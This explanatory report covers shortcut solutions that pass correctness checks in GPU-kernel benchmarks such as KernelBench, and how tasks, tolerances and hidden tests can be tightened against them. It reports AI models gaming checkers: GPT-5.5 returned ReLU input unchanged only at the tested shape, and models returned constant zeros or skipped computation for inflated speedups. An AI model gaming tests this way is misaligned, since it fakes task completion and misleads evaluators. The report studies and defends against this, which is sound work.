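# Shortcut solutions that pass correctness checks in code-generation benchmarks, and how specifications can be tightened against them

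## How a benchmark decides that code is correct

In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 was asked to write fast GPU code for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the benchmark's automatic check accepted the program and credited it with a 374-fold speedup (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *KernelBench-Verified*, 2026).

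A code-generation benchmark is a collection of programming tasks on which researchers compare AI models. The checker, a program that replaces human review, runs each submission on test inputs and compares its outputs with those of a trusted implementation, called the reference. A shortcut solution passes this comparison without doing the intended work. Shortcuts occur wherever tests decide correctness, including in ordinary software, but they are easiest to study in benchmarks for GPU kernels, where the programs are short and skipping work directly raises the score.

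### Kernels and the KernelBench tasks

A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a GPU, the type of processor on which most AI models run. In an introductory example from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, a kernel adds two lists of N numbers using N threads, each of which adds one pair. Most AI researchers never write a kernel themselves and instead use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that specialists have already tuned. A tuned kernel for a new operation may take years to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer architecture, appeared five years after the Transformer itself. The benchmark was built to measure whether language models could write fast kernels.

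KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Each task is a short Python file. The simplest example, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's blog post *KernelBench*, adds two vectors. Its file defines the reference, a class named `Model` that returns `a + b`. A function named `get_inputs` generates two vectors of 128 random numbers each, and another function supplies any settings the reference needs at the start (addition needs none). The language model receives the whole file, including the input generator, and has to return a class named `ModelNew` that gives the same results using kernels it writes itself. The example answer replaces `a + b` with a kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, in which each thread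 adds one pair of numbers.

The checker compiles the submission, draws five sets of random inputs, and runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on each. The values change from set to set, but the shape of the inputs (their dimensions) stays fixed. If the outputs agree on all five sets, the submission counts as correct. The checker then does three warm-up runs, times 100 more, and takes the mean. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the submission's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

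Correctness alone would measure very little here, because the prompt already contains a correct program that a model could return under the new name. The user needs a faster program, so Ouyang and colleagues score a model by fast_p, the share of tasks on which its submission is correct and has a speedup greater than p. Setting p to 0 gives the plain correctness rate, and fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the model wrote a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch. This metric relies heavily on the correctness check, because once a submission passes, any computation it skips improves its result.

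In the first evaluation, the best models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, matched PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. By May 2026, when Zhang and colleagues ran their tests with a stricter check than the original, GPT-5.5 could produce at least one correct kernel in five attempts on 98 percent of the tasks. The benchmark had also changed between the two evaluations. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, a range in which rounding errors can swamp the result, and added 14 harder tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later counted 43 tasks removed by METR's various filters. The lab preferred to repair tasks where it could. In the revision described in *KernelBench v0.1*, it rewrote tasks whose operations cancelled each other out, offered a wider choice of random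 inputs, and enlarged the tensors (arrays of numbers) so that most of the smaller tasks would run for 1 to 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task's running time rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, part of the UK government's open collection of AI evaluations, also uses version 0.1 and keeps the rule that all five trials must pass. In the KernelBench README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* entry, the team says it does not review individual kernels and leaves users to verify results. Many users rely on the checker instead. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Checker* that its verdicts are now used to rank models publicly and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model trained this way learns to write kernels that pass, but these may contain errors the checker misses.

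### The acceptance rule

Two correct kernels seldom agree to the last digit. A GPU rounds after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a parallel kernel rarely adds in the same order as the reference. In the matrix multiplication that Ouyang and colleagues print as their sample task, every output element is a sum of 131,072 products. Exact equality would fail nearly everyone. The checker therefore applies a tolerance, through a PyTorch function whose rule the documentation page, PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, sets out. With the submission and the reference in its two places, the rule is:

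|submission − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol sets one proportional to the size of the reference value. If both are 0.01 and the reference value is 2.0, the permitted difference is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.03, so 2.02 passes and 2.05 fails. Every element of the output must be within its limit, so the sample matrix multiplication fails if even one of its 65,536 elements is not.

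The original tolerance was 0.01 for both terms, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab itself called generous; it wanted to leave room for lower precision and for different algorithms. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, quote a later version of the check with 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. (In the line they quote, the submission stands in the second place, so that rtol multiplies its value and not the reference's. For numbers that nearly agree this makes almost no difference.)

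No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, a consequence of the halting problem, so Ouyang and colleagues settled on random testing as a practical substitute. To check whether five random draws of the inputs were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels with five draws and with a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every draw in both tests, 19 gave wrong values on every draw in both, and the remaining 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some draws and failed others.

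That is decent evidence that five draws do about as well as a hundred from the same generator, but it doesn't apply to errors that the generator can never trigger. Du and colleagues give the example of inputs drawn between 0 and 1. Deleting a ReLU changes nothing on such numbers, so further draws give the same result.

### What the authors intended, what the task specifies and what passes

Of the programs a model might submit for a task, some do what the task's authors intended, some satisfy the specification, and some pass the checker. The specification is everything that fixes what the task demands, including the prompt, the reference, the input generator, the tolerance and any rules on method. Ideally, the same programs would meet all three standards. A shortcut solution passes the checker but doesn't do what the authors intended.

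Some shortcuts satisfy the specification and others violate it, and the repair depends on which. Ouyang and colleagues describe the input generator as fixing "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". Read literally, that description makes an unchanged copy of the input a valid answer to the ReLU task, because the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. More tests within that specification would not catch the shortcut, so the input generator has to change. A kernel whose threads occasionally read a value before another thread has finished writing it, giving a wrong result in perhaps one run in fifty, already violates the specification, and more runs would probably expose it.

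The designers' intent is not always obvious either. KernelBench tests each kernel at one fixed shape. The Stanford lab chose this because it wanted cheap kernels specialised to a given size. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice with the example of a GPT-5.5 kernel whose loop count is fixed at 64, the number of channels in the test. This lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With more than 64 channels it would give wrong results. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, treats the fixed shape as a weakness because kernels pass at the chosen size and fail elsewhere. Both positions seem defensible, since a specialised kernel suits someone who runs one network at one size but not someone who wants a library function. Benchmark designers can settle the matter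 by stating which sizes a kernel must handle and testing those.

Shortcuts get through four gaps:

- **The task is trivial.** Its correct output is constant or nearly so, and a submission can produce it without any real computation.
- **The inputs are too narrow.** On the numbers tested, the intended function and some simpler one give the same output, as with ReLU.
- **The tolerance is too loose.** Wrong numbers lie close enough to the right ones to pass.
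- **The method is left unstated.** The authors wanted a new kernel, but the checker looks only at outputs. The original prompt gave models "complete freedom to choose the set of operators you want to replace", and the patterns that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed include submissions that call an existing library for the whole job, or write a kernel and never use it.

### Wrong verdicts, bugs and tampering

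A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a solution that should fail, and a false rejection when it fails one that should pass. Shortcuts are false acceptances, and stricter checks meant to catch them also reject valid solutions. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness on Level 1 fell from 99 to 83 percent. They attribute the drop mainly to the rejection of valid kernels that add their terms in a different order, based on an estimate that rounding error in large sums can reach 0.0006.

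Testing with extreme inputs can also reject correct code. Du and colleagues rebuilt the testing recipe that Sarkar proposes, which draws inputs across a very wide range of magnitudes, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. No code for the original was available, so the count applies only to the reconstruction. They also found two Level 3 tasks on which the reference's results at ordinary and double precision differ by more than the test's tolerance, so a pass or fail on those tasks does not show whether a kernel is correct.

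Many false acceptances come from honest bugs, which are failed attempts at the intended computation, rather than from shortcuts. Sarkar planted typical bugs in a set of test kernels, including a missing factor of one half and a missing square root. Du and colleagues did this on a larger scale by making small automatic changes to correct kernels for 188 tasks and keeping the 7,384 faulty versions that at least one valid input could expose. The official check missed 16.9 percent of them. This is the check's miss rate on planted bugs, not an estimate of how often models submit shortcuts. The two problems overlap in practice, because a kernel that omits a step by mistake may have the same code as one that omits it to save time, and a better test input catches both.

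Tampering differs from a shortcut because it raises the score by altering the checker, the timer or the test files, so the submitted computation hardly matters. The defence is to protect the evaluation system. A shortcut can pass a checker that is working exactly as written, so the remedy has to start with the task's requirements and tests.

"Shortcut" describes the solution and implies nothing about the model's motive, which often can't be determined from the code. Even the simpler question of whether a kernel does its job is hard to answer by reading it. Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, examine 453 kernels that had passed stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. The models were told to judge whether each kernel computed the right function or got its score by incorrect means. Both judges objected to the same six kernels, and only one judge objected to each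 of 42 others. The researchers then cleared two of the six as legitimate specialisation, including the one with the loop fixed at 64. One of the remaining four, written by the model Kimi K2.6, computed hinge loss, a measure of classification error. It matched its target values to the rows of a table, whereas PyTorch matches them to the columns. Both judges labelled it a hack, but a programmer who had misremembered PyTorch's rule for combining arrays of different dimensions could have written the same line.

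## Tasks whose correct answer takes almost no work

Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A task that asks for mean(softmax(x)) on a list of 1,000 numbers therefore has the answer 0.001 whatever x is, and a program that writes 0.001 without reading its input is correct. METR came across tasks of this kind when it filtered KernelBench.

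A task is degenerate when its correct output is constant or nearly so. Better test inputs expose the ReLU shortcut, but they can't expose a program that returns 1/n, because it matches the reference on every input. That program also fully satisfies the specification, so the fault is entirely in the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing property task validity: a system should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. One of the paper's examples comes from τ-bench, where AI agents handle requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark accepts an empty reply to them. An agent that always returns nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's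 GPT-4o passes 35 percent.

### Three tasks that always return zero

Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 tasks in KernelBench whose references return zero for every input, and left all three out of their results. On each task, GPT-5.5 had submitted code that directly returned a tensor of zeros.

| Problem | Operations in the reference | PyTorch's time | GPT-5.5's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3D convolution, group normalisation, mean | 1.54 ms | 71 |
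| 80 | matrix multiplication, maximum, subtraction of the mean, GELU | 0.386 ms | 34 |
| 83 | 3D convolution, group normalisation, minimum with 0, clamp to 0–1, dropout | 4.27 ms | 235 |

In Problem 83, after the convolution and normalisation, the reference takes the smaller of each value and 0, which leaves nothing positive. It then clamps the values to the range from 0 to 1, which raises every negative value to 0. For example, −1.2, 0.4 and 3 become −1.2, 0 and 0 after the first step, and all 0 after the second. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, has no effect because every value is already 0.

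In problem 80, the matrix multiplication produces a row of numbers for each input, and the reference keeps only the largest, as a row of length one. It then subtracts the mean of that row. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the subtraction always gives 0. GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) then maps 0 to 0.

Problem 23 uses group normalisation, which divides the channels of the convolution's output into groups, then shifts and rescales each group so that its values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reference then averages the whole normalised output, and the result is 0 because each group has mean 0.

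The large operation at the start of each task, normally the slowest part, therefore has no effect on the answer. These three tasks in a hundred distort the average considerably. Zhang and colleagues average speedups with the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. Over the 96 other Level 2 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, its average speedup was 0.85, somewhat slower than PyTorch. Adding the three results above would raise it to about 0.98.

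### Does problem 23 return zero for all weights?

Zhang and colleagues write that the three references give zero "regardless of input data or weights". For problems 80 and 83 this is right, because their last steps turn any numbers into zero. For problem 23 it holds only for some weights. PyTorch's group normalisation has two learned numbers for each channel c, a scale γ_c and a bias β_c, and applies them to each normalised value z:

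y = γ_c × z + β_c

PyTorch starts with every scale at 1 and every bias at 0, so y equals z and the mean is zero. In general, the mean of the whole output is the average over all channels of

γ_c × (mean of z in channel c) + β_c

Normalisation makes the channel means cancel within a group, but it doesn't make each of them zero. Suppose a group has two channels with means of 0.3 and −0.3. They cancel if their scales are equal, but scales of 1 and 2 give 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, a sum that changes with the input. Training normally changes both the scales and the biases, so the same operations in a trained network would not return a constant.

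The leaderboard for Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system that writes kernels, includes a version of the task that changes only the biases. Its reference code raises each bias 0.02 above the default, with the comment "make sure its nonzero", so the correct output is 0.02 for every input. The top kernel on the leaderboard ignores the input and the convolution, averages the 16 biases, and copies the result into all 128 outputs, for a speedup of 128.5. Giving the channels in a group different scales would have made the correct output depend on the input.

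Another model-written kernel, on the unsigned web page *2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean*, achieves a 52-fold speedup by filling the output with zeros. The model's explanation limits this shortcut to the default bias, which is more accurate than the claim that the output is always zero. Excluding the task was still justified, because KernelBench runs its networks untrained, with the bias at its default value.

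### Detecting constant tasks

Hidden tests cannot expose these cases. Zhang and colleagues' hidden suite uses the standard inputs and three altered versions of them (multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1), and the negative inputs catch the ReLU shortcut. On problem 80, however, the submission and the reference both return zeros for every input, so neither more tests nor a tighter tolerance would help.

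The alternative is to test the reference itself before any model attempts the task. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference for each of the 250 tasks on inputs from three random seeds (starting points for the random number generator) under each of the four distributions. Their detector flags a task if the output is the same for all three seeds under every distribution. It flagged only problems 23, 80 and 83.

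Testing with a single input distribution would have wrongly flagged some tasks as constant. In METR's example, relu(x − 2), the output is 0 for every seed if x lies between 0 and 1, because x − 2 is always negative. Multiplying the inputs by 3 raises some of them above 2, and the output starts to vary. When Zhang and colleagues used the standard distribution alone, they flagged more tasks, mostly deep networks from Level 3. The outputs of these untrained networks were so small that rounding error hid the differences between seeds. All of these tasks varied under at least one of the rescaled distributions.

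"False alarm" perhaps understates the problem with these tasks. If a task's output is constant on its standard inputs and the checker uses only those inputs, a constant answer will still pass. New inputs would fix a task like relu(x − 2), whereas problem 83 needs new operations.

The detector also has limits. PyTorch sets the scales and biases of group normalisation to 1 and 0 whatever the seed, so the twelve runs could not have shown that problem 23 depends on them, and algebra was needed to show it.

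A detector that looks for identical outputs can also miss tasks whose outputs are only nearly constant. For example, the mean squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 has an expected value of 1/6 and typically varies by only about 0.0002 from one draw to the next. A program that always returned 0.1667 would pass KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. METR found that loss functions, which measure a model's error, often behave this way as input size grows. It repaired some of these tasks by randomising the spread of the input values. In this example, tripling every value raises the answer from 1/6 to 1.5, so a fixed answer fails.

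### The METR and robust-kbench filters

In February 2025, METR used a set of filters to carry out the first large clean-up of KernelBench's tasks. It was mainly concerned that a submission could store an output and return it again if the answer hardly changed. Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark robust-kbench and a longer set of filters based on METR's. It applied these filters to the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2.

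| Reason for removing a task | METR | Lange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs are close to zero | between −0.01 and 0.01 | between −0.01 and 0.01 |
| Outputs barely vary between seeds | no figure given | standard deviation below 0.01 |
| Outputs are nearly uniform along an axis of the tensor | no figure given | no figure given |
| New inputs barely change the output | no separate test | variation below 0.01 |
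| The reference does unnecessary work | no test | judged by the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

METR's post reports that 45 tasks were removed, while the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab counted 43. Neither explains the difference, but METR's figure seems more reliable because it describes METR's own work.

The filters of Lange and colleagues remove far more. In their tables, 88 of the 200 tasks fail at least one test, and 62 of these fail only the last one, in which the model judged the reference inefficient. These exclusions lowered the average speedup of their own kernel-writing system from 3.13 to 1.49. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a model trained to optimise kernels, reports an average speedup of 3.12 over all 250 tasks. Some of that speedup may come from the same flawed tasks.

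One task that Lange and colleagues excluded, Level 2 problem 13, had a speedup of 123.6. Its reference implementation averages the output of a convolution over all channels, which leaves one number per position, and then applies softmax to that number. Softmax of one number x is e^x / e^x, which is always 1. The submitted kernel contains the convolution loops but never uses their result. It writes 1 into the next step, so the compiler can delete the loops.

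These filters need checking too. The reference for problem 83 always returns zero, so it should fail all four numerical tests, but Lange and colleagues list it in their tables as passing them and failing only the model's judgement. They give no explanation, and the entry looks like a mistake. Problem 23 fails three of the numerical tests but passes the one for outputs close to zero. This would make sense if their reference had the raised bias from Sakana AI's version, since 0.02 lies outside that test's range.

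*KernelFoundry* (2026), which describes another kernel-writing system, uses the same tasks for comparison but disputes two of the selection criteria. It considers the test for uniform axes too strict, because an axis with only two entries can easily have a low standard deviation, and reports no problems with kernels written for such tasks. It also sees no need to remove tasks with inefficient references, and notes that the model's judgements were sometimes wrong on closer inspection. The three remaining tests would keep 223 of the 250 tasks.

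### Removing tasks or repairing them

Removing a task is quick, but it can discard an important operation. Softmax, a Level 1 task, fails all four of Lange and colleagues' numerical tests, probably because its outputs sum to 1 and therefore average less than 0.001 when there are more than 1,000 of them. Softmax is one of the most common operations in modern AI models, so a kernel benchmark without it would be less useful. METR acknowledged that better starting weights or test inputs could probably repair many of the tasks it had removed.

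In version 0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab replaced a task only if no repair was possible. It also kept some of the redundant operations that METR had flagged, where they reflected normal practice or tested an unusual case. The repairs differed by level:

- **Level 1.** Some loss functions added up errors where they should have averaged them, and some tasks multiplied their inputs by a factor that pushed the outputs close to zero. The lab corrected these. It replaced two tasks outright, a cosine-similarity loss and the product of all numbers along a dimension. Such a product easily vanishes: 200 random numbers between 0 and 1 typically multiply to about 10^−87, far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can hold.
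- **Level 2.** The self-cancelling sequences that the lab rewrote included a softmax after a global mean (the fault in problem 13) and layers that enlarged an image only for the next layer to shrink it again. The lab also restored missing layers.
- **Level 3.** Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, carried their internal state over from one call to the next, so the output depended on earlier runs. They now take the state as an input and return it as an output, a change that METR had also made.

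Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, and a repair can fail, as raising the bias in problem 23 did. The lab wrote that each Level 2 task "should now produce outputs that vary across inputs", but problems 23, 80 and 83 still returned zero when Zhang and colleagues ran what appear to be the enlarged tasks (their ReLU input has 1.6 billion numbers).

Each of the three problems looks fixable with a one-line change. Problem 83 could clamp to the range from −1 to 1, problem 80 could subtract a mean taken over the whole batch of inputs, and problem 23 could average each channel separately. The designers would then have to rerun the detector and check that the new outputs are large enough for the tolerance. When a task contains a useful operation, repairing it seems a better default than removing it, though it could be removed until the repair is done.

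### Tasks that algebra shortens

Problems 18, 42 and 44, also from Level 2, are harder to classify. The best models achieve speedups above 10x on them because algebra removes most of the computation, but the output still depends on the input.

Problem 44 applies a transposed convolution, which multiplies a small filter by each input value and places the resulting copies in the output. It then averages over all positions. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2, the filter is (3, 4), and the copies don't overlap, the output is 3, 4, 6, 8, which adds up to 21. Multiplying the sum of the inputs by the sum of the filter gives the same total, since (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. A kernel can therefore compute the total needed for the average from those two sums, without running the convolution. The reference also takes a second average, which changes nothing because only one number is left.

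Problem 18 allows a similar saving. It adds up all the outputs of a matrix multiplication, and a kernel can get the same total by adding up the weights for each input feature before multiplying. For a batch of 100 samples, this replaces 100 passes through the weight matrix with roughly one.

Zhang and colleagues keep the three tasks because the kernels still perform real, though very small, computations on the input. Lange and colleagues exclude them. Problem 44 fails all five of their tests, while 18 and 42 fail only the model's judgement of inefficiency. Their example of an inefficient reference multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix without taking advantage of the zeros off the diagonal. A kernel that just multiplies each row by one number is 51 times as fast. *KernelFoundry* would keep such tasks, arguing that the comparison remains fair.

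Whether to keep these tasks depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone who runs the diagonal multiplication every day does get the result 51 times as fast, and a good engineer would make the same change. But the speedup is weak evidence that a model can write efficient GPU code, because nearly all of it comes from a line of algebra. A benchmark could keep these tasks and report its average both with and without them.

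Algebraic shortcuts also need their algebra checked. The formula for problem 44 is exact only if every copy of the filter lies fully inside the output, but many transposed convolutions trim the edges. In the code audit by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to eight kernels that GPT-5.5 had accepted. The researchers describe these kernels as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions, with errors that happened to stay within the tolerance on all four hidden distributions.

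## Copies that pass because the test inputs are too narrow

The ReLU shortcut, which returns its input unchanged, passes because KernelBench draws that task's test inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. An earlier version of the task drew 262,144 numbers from a normal distribution, about half of them negative, and the shortcut would have failed there. The current version uses 1.6 billion numbers, but none are negative, so the test doesn't check whether a program replaces negative numbers with zero.

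GPT-5.5's submission for this task has two branches. If the input has the benchmark's shape of exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the program returns its input. For any other shape, it runs a ReLU kernel that handles negative numbers correctly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberate cheating, since the second branch would get the program through a test at any other size. The two branches alone are weak evidence, because careful programmers also write a fast path for a known size and a general path for everything else. The stronger evidence is that the fast path returns its input, which only works if all the values are non-negative, and the input generator in the prompt was the obvious place to learn that they would be.

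### Why a 374-fold speedup is impossible

ReLU involves almost no arithmetic, so its running time depends on how fast the GPU can move numbers to and from its main memory. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, or 6.4 GB. An ordinary ReLU reads all of them and writes an output of the same size, so it moves 12.9 GB in total. The H200, the GPU in these tests, moves at most 4.8 TB per second, so an ordinary ReLU takes at least 2.7 milliseconds.

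If a kernel running at this limit were 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would need a second for the task. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab measured PyTorch's time as 6.97 milliseconds on an H100, a GPU with slower memory. A kernel could save time by working in place and writing only the values that change, but it would still have to read the whole input, which takes 1.3 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel could therefore be at most about five times as fast as PyTorch.

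Copying the input into new memory would take about as long as computing ReLU, because both read 6.4 GB and write 6.4 GB. GPT-5.5's program is fast because it returns the input tensor itself, so the output occupies the same memory as the input.

A benchmark could therefore require every output to have its own memory. The shortcut would then have to make a real copy, and its speedup would fall to roughly 1, but it would still pass the correctness check despite being wrong for every negative number. The rule would also need exceptions, because some PyTorch operations, such as reshaping a tensor, normally return the same memory with new dimensions. The rule would help when speedup is used as a training reward, since the shortcut would no longer bring any extra reward, but only better test inputs can catch the error.

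### Speed limits as a plausibility check

The same calculation works for other kernels if it also includes the arithmetic. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

- **Arithmetic.** The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion. At the GPU's peak of 990 trillion per second, they take 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory.** The two inputs and the output come to about 96 MB. At 3.35 TB per second, moving them takes 0.029 milliseconds.

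A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the larger of the two figures is the minimum run time. If a kernel finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. The lab also recommends looking more closely at kernels that come very near the limit, because the estimate assumes perfect use of the hardware.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used this limit in an automatic check for 59 KernelBench tasks, flagging any kernel whose running time was more than 10 percent below it. They combined the check with a review by a language model, which also received a description of the work the kernel should do. They found that without their integrity checks, reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

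The assumptions behind the limit can make the check flag valid kernels or miss ones that skip work. KernelBench's inputs are 32-bit numbers, but a kernel may convert them to 16-bit numbers, which the GPU processes much faster. A limit calculated for 32-bit arithmetic would wrongly flag such kernels, so Hari and colleagues used a 16-bit limit for this check. Their estimate also assumes that the GPU reads each number from main memory only once. The GPU's on-chip memory is often too small for that, so even a good kernel takes longer than the limit. A kernel that skips some of the work may then also take longer than the limit and escape the check.

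A correct kernel can also beat a speed limit based on the operations in the reference. Agarwal and colleagues describe a GPT-5.6 kernel that multiplies upper-triangular matrices, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero. PyTorch computes the full product and then sets the lower half to zero, whereas the kernel never computes that half, which is a real saving that a user would want. An impossible-looking speed should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an automatic rejection. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 kernels for CPUs and GPUs, follows this approach. Its speed limits and source-code scan together flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, few enough for people to read.

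Speed checks work well for catching impossibly fast kernels, but they miss incorrect kernels that run at believable speeds. Agarwal and colleagues investigated a softmax kernel only because its 283-fold speedup was physically impossible, and found that it had written just 0.3 percent of its output. Another incorrect softmax kernel had a 1.741-fold speedup, and they considered it their best result for two days.

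### Testing with other values

Zhang and colleagues' hidden test suite uses four versions of the inputs, each targeting different faults. The model doesn't see the three altered versions when it writes its kernel.

| Inputs | Faults they are meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Errors on the standard inputs |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Loss of precision near zero, and division by very small numbers |
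| Multiplied by −1 | Wrong handling of negative numbers |

A submission counts as correct only if it passes all four. On the negated inputs, ReLU should return zero everywhere, but GPT-5.5's program returns numbers as low as −1 and fails. The researchers measure speed only on the standard inputs, so their timings stay comparable with other KernelBench results.

Scaling the inputs exposes a different type of fault. In Level 2 problem 37, GPT-5.5 had to write a group normalisation, which requires the variance of each group of numbers. Its kernel calculates this as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is mathematically correct and needs only one pass over the data, but it subtracts two numbers that may be almost equal. For example, the values 1000.1 and 1000.3 have a variance of 0.01. The mean of their squares is 1,000,400.05 and the square of their mean is 1,000,400.04.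 In this range, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so both round to the same number and the variance comes out as 0.

The kernel's error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but rose to 0.236 on inputs three times as large and to 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size. Calculating the mean first and then the squared distances from it would avoid the problem, but would require a second pass over the data. Unlike the ReLU program, this kernel is written to do the whole computation, and many human programmers have made the same mistake.

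Negation exposed the most failures for every model and at every level. About 30 percent of those failures also appeared on one of the scaled inputs, so the transformations mostly expose different faults.

Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks on which at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard inputs but failed a hidden test. There were 35 such tasks, or 14 percent of the 250. Of these, 29 (11.6 percent) were affected only by the hidden tests, and 6 (2.4 percent) were also affected by the study's second correction, a faster PyTorch baseline. Most of the 35 were simple, with 26 from Level 1, 7 from Level 2 and 2 from Level 3. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

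The 14 percent figure counts tasks on which at least one of seven models failed, so the share of individual kernels that fail is probably much lower. It also includes numerical mistakes like the one in problem 37, so it is an upper bound on the share of tasks where the hidden tests caught a shortcut.

Simple multiplication can also produce inputs that make no sense for a task. Zhang and colleagues first ran each reference on all four versions and dropped 2 of the 1,000 combinations because the reference crashed or returned infinite or undefined values. This filter misses invalid inputs that still produce finite results, such as class labels of −3 and 3 where the task expects −1 and 1. Budanaz and colleagues instead allow valid input values to be defined for each task, which takes more work but avoids the problem.

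### A wider choice of random inputs

KernelBench v0.1 offers a different remedy. Its function `rand_mix` draws the inputs from a pool of distributions, and the user can either name one or leave the choice to chance. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists five:

- normal
- uniform between −1 and 1
- Laplace, which resembles the normal distribution but produces more extreme values
- exponential, always positive
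- lognormal, always positive

The first three distributions would expose the ReLU program almost at once, but the last two would miss it because they never produce a negative number. If the checker picked one of the five uniformly at random for each of its five trials, the probability that the program would receive only positive inputs is (2/5)⁵, or about 1 percent. Someone who chose the lognormal distribution for every trial would always accept the program.

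The pool is harder to predict than four fixed transformations, which Zhang and colleagues admit a model could anticipate. But none of the five distributions is concentrated near zero, so they are less likely to reveal the faults that multiplying by 0.01 is meant to find. The main weakness of `rand_mix` is that it's optional, so a task that needs it may never call it. According to the lab, tasks use the normal distribution by default, but the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues print uses the uniform one.

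Inputs can be too narrow in ways other than sign or size. In one *HPCAgent-Bench* task, a program searches a list for a match. The AI agents could read an input generator that always placed the only match in one particular part of the list, although the task didn't require this. Twelve final answers, seven by the model Qwen3.8-27B and five by Kimi-K2.7, searched that part first. They are correct on every input the visible generator can produce, but return the wrong match if the list contains an earlier one. Multiplying the numbers by −1 or drawing them from a Laplace distribution would not reliably reveal this. Budanaz and colleagues caught all twelve because the benchmark grades with a second generator, hidden from the agents, that plants an earlier match in every list. Someone had to anticipate this particular assumption to write that generator.

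### Should the tests vary the shape as well?

Zhang and colleagues vary the input values but always keep the benchmark's tensor shape, partly because of the ReLU program. On a 1,000 × 1,000 tensor, that program would run its correct branch and pass even if half the numbers were negative. It fails only when the tensor is exactly 4,096 × 393,216 and contains negative numbers.

Their other reason is that fast kernels depend on known dimensions. The programmer uses them to decide how many threads work together, how much on-chip memory to reserve, and how to divide a matrix into tiles. A thread can load four numbers at once only if the dimensions keep the memory addresses aligned. Tests with other channel counts would reject the kernel whose loop is fixed at 64, even though it does what the task asked and an expert might have written it the same way.

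A second kernel by GPT-5.5 is harder to defend. It is for a Level 3 vision model whose reference describes each part of an image with 512 numbers by default. The test uses 128, and the kernel's loop stops there. At the default setting, the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms in each sum and return a wrong answer without warning. Zhang and colleagues accept it as legitimate specialisation because it is correct for the tested configuration. A safer version would check the dimension and either reject other sizes or pass them to a general kernel. The ReLU program checks its dimensions and has a general kernel to fall back on, so a program's form is a poor guide to its correctness.

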